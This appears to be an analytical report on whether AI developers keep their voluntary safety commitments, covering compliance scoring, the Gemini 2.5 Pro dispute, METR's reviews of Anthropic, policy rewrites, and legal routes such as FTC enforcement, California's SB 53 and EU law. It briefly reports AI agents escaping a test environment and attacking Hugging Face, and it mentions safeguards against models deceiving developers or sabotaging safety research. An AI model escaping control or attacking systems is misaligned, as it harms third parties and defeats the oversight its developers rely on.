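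The eight commitments were too loose to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 smaller items taken word for word from the text. One commitment, for example, covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. That commitment became three items: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored 1 on an item if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers found no such documents. They counted only what companies had released by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

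The average score was about 53 percent, although the abstract of the conference version gives 54 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 items, or 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. The results section gives that average as 22.9 percent, but it could not have been higher than about 21 percent, because none of the other five companies met all three items.

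A score of zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company could guard its weights very well and say nothing about it, perhaps with good reason, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief.

A score of 1 does not prove that a company kept its promise, either. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they did not build models that produce any. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms stops it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to give credit for good steps even if a company's other conduct conflicted with them. That is a defensible way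 to score such a vague promise, but a judge would have had to weigh the conflicting conduct too.

The scores come closest to findings of breach where companies promised to publish something. The companies had said they would report the limitations and suitable uses of significant new models. The researchers found no adequate report from OpenAI on either point for its flagship model. OpenAI could respond by producing the document or by arguing that the commitments did not cover the model. That second argument would be harder for the eight companies that signed in September 2023, because their version compares a new model with the company's own previous best, while the July version that OpenAI signed refers to the "current industry frontier".

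The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps companies advertise their models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Membership may help companies keep their promises, or companies with large safety teams may be more likely to join.

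SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has scored the promises themselves. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) rates the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria that SaferAI drew from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

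A company can get a low score from SaferAI without having broken its framework. A low score may even mean that the framework is hard to break, because a company that sets no numerical limit cannot exceed one. Adding firm limits would raise a company's score and also make it easier for critics to identify breaches. Anyone who uses such rankings to decide which companies to trust should therefore check separately whether companies follow their frameworks.

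Outsiders can tell much more easily whether a company has broken a promise when the promise has a deadline. In February 2025 xAI published a draft of the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. In May the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, pointed out that the deadline had passed without a revised version, which anyone could confirm without access to xAI's records. The company published a new framework in August, and the delay seems to have had few consequences beyond some bad press.

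### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most extensive public dispute over a broken AI safety promise began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. Google released it without a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations. Tulsee Doshi, Google's product lead for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The public was already using the model by then. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller report on 28 April. The model became generally available in June.

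On 30 June campaigners from PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, held a mock trial of Google outside its London AI offices. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute). According to Time magazine, however, the institute got access to Gemini 2.5 only after its public release.

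Google and the campaigners could both be sincere, because they disagreed about the meaning of a few words that nobody had defined. The signatories in Seoul had promised to assess risks before "deploying" a model. The campaigners considered a model deployed once the public could use it, while Google treated an experimental release as an earlier stage that required less disclosure.

The companies had also promised "public transparency" about how they assess and manage risks, but they set no deadline. Google could argue that 22 days was soon enough, and a company that took a year could argue the same. The companies had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in testing, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. They were to consider tests by their home governments and other outsiders "as appropriate". Google's home government is the US government, so the British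 institute's late access did not clearly break this promise either.

The campaigners had the stronger argument about deployment. A model that the public can use can do harm whatever its maker calls it, and if developers could postpone their duties by labelling releases experimental, they could avoid most of them. But this does not establish a breach, because Google said it had tested the model before the release, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise. The complaint about late publication fails because the commitments set no deadline. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, since Google's documents gave little detail about who they were or when they had seen the model. The 2023 White House commitments might have helped the campaigners more, because Google had promised in them to report on significant "public releases", and an experimental release to the public is still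 public. However, those commitments do not set a deadline for the reports either.

Nobody had the job of choosing between these readings. Britain and South Korea had obtained the commitments, but the text did not appoint either government to judge compliance. The AI Security Institute presumably knew when it had received the model and what it had found. But it needs companies' consent for that kind of access, which gives it a reason not to accuse one of them in public. The British government did not publicly rule on the charge. The parliamentarians could ask questions and embarrass Google, but the accusation they signed did not amount to a finding of breach.

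The letter asked Google to define deployment to include any publicly accessible model, commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports, and name its outside testers. These requests were sensible, and meeting them would have supplied most of what the Seoul text lacked. But they came 15 months after the text was signed, from people who were not party to it, so Google was free to ignore them.

The FTC can demand internal documents, which no campaigner can. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October 2026 that the agency had opened an investigation covering the whole AI industry. But the FTC enforces the law, so it would examine whether a company had deceived people or broken a statute, and a company can break a voluntary promise without doing either.

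### What an invited evaluator can see

The campaigners had to argue from Google's web pages. Evaluators whom a company invites in can see much more. The main example is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. On 20 October 2026, three of its staff assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

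The reviewers read the private version of the report and worked from that document alone. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or blacked out any part of it but did neither, and they made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, which readers of the public report could not have discovered.

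Even so, this was not a finding of breach. The reviewers assessed whether the risk was low, not whether Anthropic had followed its own policy. They had no authority to rule on either question, and Anthropic had no duty to change anything in response. Anthropic does sometimes respond to reviews. After METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in the spring, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version as they had discussed. METR said it would publish a further review if the changes affected its opinions. An evaluator with the right to publish can put some pressure on a company in this way.

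A second review, published on 5 November, came closer to a ruling. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. In the public version of its August report, the company described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. It sounded less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There it gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. The evaluators calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

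In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

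A company would break its promise by crossing a threshold and then failing to do what the policy requires, not by crossing the threshold alone. In this case, whether the company has to act depends on the standard of proof. If it must act unless it can rule out a crossing, an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty should trigger action. If it must act only when a crossing is more likely than not, the same estimate falls just short of requiring action. Courts settle in advance who has to prove what, but here the company both made the estimate and decided how much doubt to tolerate.

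The public could not check the evaluators' work either. The evaluators had spent about 11 weeks with internal data and had interviewed staff, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that worried the evaluators. His concern is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's interests. He added that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy, which leaves the final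 judgment to the company.

The terms of access matter as much as the evaluator's skill, and they vary widely. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- On the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.
- On the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact passages, but they can dispute the redactions in public.
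- On the third, they have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee.

In October, six METR staff started work on the third tier, with company laptops and office space, but Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. OpenAI's terms for a pilot review in July and August were more restrictive. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal whether it had.

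An evaluator that is allowed to publish its conclusions, and to say where the company has redacted something, can at least warn the public that something is missing. Without that right, readers cannot tell whether the company has censored a report.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds it. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it reviews, although they give it access and free use of their models. That makes it about as independent as an invited evaluator can be, but a company could still decline to invite it back. Accenture, a consulting firm, has closer ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a developer while having other significant business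 with it.

Anthropic seems to accept much of this in principle. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, so it arguably meets this standard. But a partner that hopes to sell more consulting alongside Anthropic has an obvious reason to soften its criticism.

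Better access and cleaner funding would still leave a problem that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers more basic. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature. Companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She is right about the largest claims, such as that a model's risk is low, but smaller promises are easier to check. An evaluator working inside a company could readily establish whether it ran a particular test before a particular release, and the developers could ask for a published yes or no on that before researchers agree on how to measure risk.

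### Rewriting the promise

Even a perfectly informed evaluator has to judge a company against its written commitments, and a company can rewrite its own safety framework. A company that can no longer meet a requirement may change it before breaking it.

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter security rules that its policy required for more dangerous models. About a week before the release, it amended the policy so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. If its defences against such insiders were inadequate, the amendment turned what would have been a breach into compliance. Outsiders could see the change but could not tell whether the defences were adequate.

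The larger change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The policy now requires regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, and gives senior executives, the board and an outside trust a chance to block major advances in capability. But Anthropic can change any of it at any time, and Mowshowitz concluded that it amounts to "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

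Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by telling Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility in a long public reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei also pointed out that the company had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. He thinks the company probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting.

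Other developers have kept similar discretion over their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. In its February 2025 framework, Google presented its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if other developers adopted them.

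These reasons deserve some weight. If the most careful developer stops and nobody else does, less careful companies may still produce equally dangerous models. Thresholds that seemed sensible in 2023 may also turn out to measure the wrong thing, and it would be foolish to keep a bad test merely because someone once promised it. Revisions can also strengthen a policy. Version 3.0, by thezvi's account, requires protection against insider threats, which partly reverses the amendment of May 2025.

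The company that made the commitment also decides whether a revision improves it or weakens it to avoid complying, usually when the old rule is about to become burdensome. Amodei's example of Mythos suggests that Anthropic can show restraint, but that is evidence about the company's character, and a promise is supposed to be useful to people who are unsure about that character.

Companies can make revisions visible, and Anthropic partly does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a separate section listing what has changed in the policy since the previous report. The changes include new thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. METR questioned the company's conclusion on the automation of AI research in November. Calvin said that Anthropic also has a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", which contains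 nothing binding about models that the company uses internally. Anyone looking for a breach would therefore first have to settle which document counted as the promise.

A joint commitment offers more protection, because one signatory cannot rewrite it alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They made no exception for what competitors might do. On a natural reading, that promise still stands and is hard to reconcile with a framework that lets a company proceed because its rivals have. The companies could reply that they set the thresholds themselves and may consider the rest of the industry when they do. The Seoul text does not clearly rule that out, and here too there is nobody to settle the question.

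Signatories could limit this by agreeing that a weaker rule takes effect only after, say, 90 days' notice, and that the old rule continues to apply to any model already in training. A company could then still correct a bad threshold, but not in the week before a release. The timetable that the six companies agreed to under the Accord does not prevent them from weakening their rules. The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 will be internal documents, so a company could adopt demanding ones in January and quietly lower them in February.

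## When does the law punish a broken voluntary promise?

A company that quietly lowers its safety standards breaks no contract, because the Accord is not one. But if it keeps telling customers that the old standards apply, it may be deceiving them, which is illegal whether or not it signed a pledge. Most penalties connected to voluntary promises work this way. A court punishes the company for misleading people, or makes it compensate someone who relied on the promise, rather than ordering it to keep its word. A few newer laws go further and require a company to do what it has written down.

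| Legal route | Who decides | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Deception under federal law | The FTC, subject to the courts | An order to stop; fines if it breaks the order |
| Deception under state law | A state court, when the attorney general sues | An injunction and a fine for each violation |
| Breach of a code under EU consumer law | National authorities and courts | An injunction and fines that vary by country |
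| Promissory estoppel | A court, when someone who relied on the promise sues | Usually compensation |
| Negligence | A court, when an injured person sues | Compensation |
| Misleading investors | A court, when investors or the securities regulator sue | Damages or fines |
| California's SB 53 | A state court, when the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

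### Deception under section 5

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement of 1983, the FTC explained that it looks for three elements before it calls a practice deceptive:

1. The company made a representation, which can be an express claim, an implied one or a misleading omission.
2. The representation is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
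3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A promise fits these elements less neatly than a factual claim does, because a sincere promise that is later broken was not a lie when it was made. But companies often repeat a promise, or leave it on display, after they have stopped keeping it. If a company's website promises not to sell customers' data and the company then sells it, the promise misleads everyone who reads it afterwards.

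In the Accord, as quoted by The Western Journal, the signatories say they believe every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely and in a way that builds trust". This is a representation, at least about what the signatories believe, but it probably doesn't meet the second element because it tells a reasonable customer nothing about what any company has done, so there is no particular fact to be misled about. It is also hard to say what a customer would have done differently without it.

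The sentence on auditors is much firmer. The signatories say they are committed to having an independent external auditor or evaluator assess each company's controls. If a company has no auditor in March 2027 but still advertises to hospitals that it follows the Accord, that is a representation, and a hospital could reasonably conclude that an outsider had checked the company's controls. The third element is materiality, and the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. The company could reply that nobody chooses an AI model for its audit arrangements. But it would have to account for a post Mark Zuckerberg wrote after the signing, which said the commitments should "give people more confidence" in the technology. A hospital's lawyers might well have asked about audits before the hospital bought the model.

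Even then, the company would probably not pay a fine. The FTC can order a company to stop deceiving people, but it generally cannot fine it for a first deception under section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also stopped the FTC from using one part of the Act to get consumers' money back directly through the courts. The agency can still seek refunds by a slower procedure if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Once a company is under an FTC order, each violation of that order can cost it more than $50,000.

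Only the FTC can enforce section 5. A competitor that loses sales because of a false safety claim can sue for damages under another federal law, the Lanham Act, but only if the claim appeared in commercial advertising or promotion.

### Google and the industry code

The FTC has cited a voluntary industry code in a case that ended in a large fine. In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built on its Gmail users' contacts, and the FTC accused the company of breaking its own privacy promises. Google settled in 2011. It paid no fine in that settlement, but it accepted a 20-year order that forbade it to misrepresent its privacy practices or its adherence to any privacy, security or other compliance programme.

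Apple's Safari browser blocked most advertisers' cookies by default. Cookies are small files that let a company follow someone from site to site. Google told Safari users that this setting had the same effect as opting out of its personalized advertising. In February 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, showed that Google had bypassed the block. Safari accepted cookies from sites to which a user had submitted a form, and Google's code made Safari behave as if the user had submitted one to Google.

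In August 2012 the US government accused Google of violating the Buzz order. Two of the three counts concerned what Google had told Safari users. The third concerned its statement that it followed the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association. The code required members to disclose how they collected and used data. Google settled for $22.5 million, then a record penalty for violating an FTC order, and denied liability.

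The penalty rested on the 2011 order. Without it, Google would probably have received a first order and no fine for the same false statements. This limits the case as a model for FTC enforcement of AI pledges, which is how people who hope for such enforcement often use it. The government also had two strong counts that did not depend on the industry code. Mayer could discover the breach because the cookies were on users' own computers, whereas the evidence about an AI company's safety tests is on the company's computers.

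The old order may still matter, because Google signed the Accord and the order's 20-year term has not ended. If Google falsely claimed to comply with the Accord, the FTC could argue that the company had misrepresented its compliance with a "security or other" programme and seek a fine at once. Google would answer that one page of principles is not a compliance programme. A newer company without such an order would face no fine until its second offence.

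### The investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord was signed, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC had started the investigation during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so a breach of the Accord cannot have prompted it.

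The FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. Together, these would let its lawyers compare what a company told the public with what its staff were doing. Curi's source added that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organizations later. By early December the agency had not announced charges or a settlement.

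The FTC's current policy suggests it would probably find it easier to act against a company that invented an audit than one whose controls were poor. In 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation. That December it cancelled an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. The FTC reasoned that a tool is not illegal just because someone might misuse it. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts this with the FTC's action against three companies that sold an advertising service called "Active Listening". The companies claimed to target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices, but were reselling lists of email addresses. One company agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each.

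Only two of the commission's five seats were filled on 1 December, when a Senate committee questioned a nominee for a third, according to National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee*. One of the two commissioners, Chairman Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force behind the December dates. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Ferguson will know the dates well, but he may be reluctant to announce that a pact his own task force oversees has failed.

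The Cato Institute also asks whether the government would wait for a judgment or settlement before imposing other sanctions. Section 5 lets a company defend itself before it is penalized, but that protection would mean little if other officials could punish the company first.

### The states go first

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Most states have consumer-protection laws that resemble section 5, and many allow fines for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and several other wrongs, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Its attorney general also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The suit concerns ChatGPT, which is already on the market.

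California's suit of 16 November is more relevant to frontier developers' promises because it concerns models that OpenAI had not released. In July, AI agents running on experimental models escaped OpenAI's test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly given the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and that it did not follow its own internal policies.

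A company does not normally break the law by violating an internal policy. But if it advertises strict controls while its staff ignore the policy that sets them, a prosecutor can use that policy to show that the advertisement was misleading. A prosecutor could use a safety framework in the same way.

Bonta also had subpoena power, which the campaigners against Google lacked. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He complains that the company has sent little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, but it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

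Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties. The state's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided the case.

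### Firm promises in European law

In the European Union, legislators wrote the difference between vague and firm promises into a statute. Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers a business that has undertaken to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks it. The breach counts as misleading if three further conditions hold:

- The commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified".
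- The business indicates in its marketing or sales that it is bound by the code.
- The practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that he would not otherwise have taken.

A promise of "robust" controls would fail the first condition, while the promise to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 should pass it. The other conditions could be harder to meet. A company could sign the Accord in Washington and never mention it to European customers. It could also argue that it never undertook to be bound by a text generally described as voluntary. Finally, the directive protects consumers, so a bank that bought an AI system after reading the same claim would need to rely on other law.

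National authorities and courts apply the directive, and in some countries, such as Germany, competitors can sue too. Penalties vary, but for serious cases that authorities in several countries pursue together, the maximum fine under national law must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. The directive also bans businesses from falsely claiming to have signed a code, and this ban applies without proof that the claim influenced customers.

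### People who relied on the promise

Deception law mainly protects customers. Someone else who relied on a promise may be able to use promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise that never became a contract. American courts usually require that the promisor should reasonably have expected the other person to act on the promise, that the person did act on it, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy to what justice requires, which often means compensating the person for the loss. English courts generally do not let people sue on this basis alone.

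In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave two newspapers damaging court records about an opposing candidate. Reporters promised not to name him. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job the same day. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that there was no contract, because a reporter and a source do not normally think they are making one. It later upheld a $200,000 award under promissory estoppel.

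The AI companies' pledges are much less suited to such a claim. The reporters promised a specific thing to one man, who was harmed within hours when they broke their word, whereas a developer that signs the Accord makes a broad promise to everybody. The most plausible claimant would be a rival. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months because OpenAI had clearly promised to delay its own, and OpenAI then released early, Anthropic could try to recover its losses from the delay. OpenAI would reply that nobody could reasonably rely on a voluntary pledge, and an honour clause like the one in *Rose and Frank* would make that defence very strong.

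An injured person might also use the pledge as evidence of what a careful company does. Cato suggests that courts could come to treat the Accord's practices as an industry standard, which might then apply to companies that never signed. Courts already consider custom when they decide whether someone was negligent, though they do not have to follow it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but the judge, Learned Hand, thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer without an external auditor would therefore be in a weak position if most of its competitors had one. The victim would still have to show that an audit would probably have prevented the harm.

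### Investors and puffery

Investors can sue a company that misled them about safety. Under the main American rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, that they relied on it when buying or selling shares, and that the deception caused them to lose money. Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia have long had public shareholders, but the rule also covers private sales of shares.

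Companies usually argue that their statements were puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a sensible investor to rely on. This defence often succeeds with codes of conduct. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010, after the company found that he had broken its ethics code. Shareholders sued because the company had promoted the code while he was violating it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such codes describe how a company hopes people will behave and do not guarantee that they will.

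The defence is riskier when executives know of a specific danger. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Boeing already knew a flight-control system posed a safety problem and was redesigning it. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Because they settled, no court decided in that case whether the statement was puffery. Read alone, it sounds at least as vague as most AI safety pledges.

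An AI company's liability could therefore depend on its own records. A general statement that it takes safety seriously probably carries little legal risk, but a statement that its new model is safe would be risky if an auditor had just told its board the opposite. The Accord requires reports to the board, which makes such a record more likely to exist. But investors usually sue after bad news has lowered the share price, so a skipped audit that never becomes public is unlikely to lead to a case.

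### When the law adopts the promise

California has taken a more direct approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. If a company does not comply with its framework, only the attorney general can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

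SB 53 thus provides a responsible party, an official who can investigate, a sanction and a court to impose it, but it lets the company decide most of what the duty requires. A company can also change its framework, provided that it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It can therefore start following a weaker rule before explaining it to the public.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI missing its deadline, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

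Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Based on its tests and its experts' judgment, the company had concluded that this model did not. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

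The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding is public.

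The criticism of the timing is persuasive because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have corrected it at any point. A company that can wait to explain its rules until it applies them has nearly as much freedom as one without rules. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a judge might hesitate to do the same here because courts also want people to have fair warning before they are penalized. A ruling on that question would show developers how carefully they have to write their frameworks.

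SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attack was serious, but the law's reporting rules focus on physical harm and catastrophic risks. This may be why the title page of Bonta's complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In August OpenAI itself asked California to make developers monitor models for conduct like the attack during training and evaluation.

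California's process for validating AI auditors, enacted in October 2026, could also give some substance to the Accord's promise of independent audits, because officials and judges will have a public standard for assessing a company's choice of auditor. It would be easier to show that a company had misled customers about its audit if the auditor had sought but failed to get the state's validation.

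The European Union has gone furthest in connecting a voluntary text to binding duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail how to do this. Its measures include writing a safety framework, sending the Commission a report on each covered model and, with some exceptions, bringing in independent evaluators. In August 2025 the Commission and a board of national representatives gave the code an authority its drafters could not, by approving it as an adequate way of complying with the Act.

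Companies can choose whether to sign the code. A signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses has to show this another way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act applies to both.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. It fines companies for breaking the Act, so departing from the code is not automatically an offence. But a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest defence, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million. In California, OpenAI's alleged breach would cost the company at most $1 million for each violation the court found.

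### Will companies promise less?

If the law punishes only broken promises, a company can protect itself by promising little. Its lawyers will replace "will" with "aim to" and delete the numbers. The most candid companies may face more lawsuits than those that said nothing. American privacy law has had this problem for decades. The FTC could punish a website for breaking its privacy policy, so companies learned to write policies that allowed them to do almost anything with users' data.

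AI companies show some signs of the same behaviour. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, which Calvin considers weak. This may be one example, since a company that expects the state to enforce one document has an obvious reason to put its more ambitious promises in another. The six companies' use of the words "aim to" for their January board meetings may be another example. But lawyers may not be responsible for either choice, since a company that fears its rivals also has reasons to keep its options open.

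Defenders of liability can reply that customers have little reason to trust a promise that a company can break without penalty. Suppose two developers both promise to delay a dangerous model, but only one means it. Without liability, customers cannot easily tell them apart. If breaking the promise carries a penalty, the insincere developer is more likely to stay silent, so the public gets fewer promises but has more reason to believe them. The law can also spare honest mistakes. SB 53's ban on misleading statements, for instance, exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

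That reply works only if someone notices when a company stays silent. A large customer can insist on an audit before it buys, but a person whose hospital is hacked by an escaped AI agent can't, because they were never a customer. Legislators can deal with silence by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, as California did with SB 53, but a developer can still make its framework undemanding. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company choose its own voluntary plan and be honest about it.

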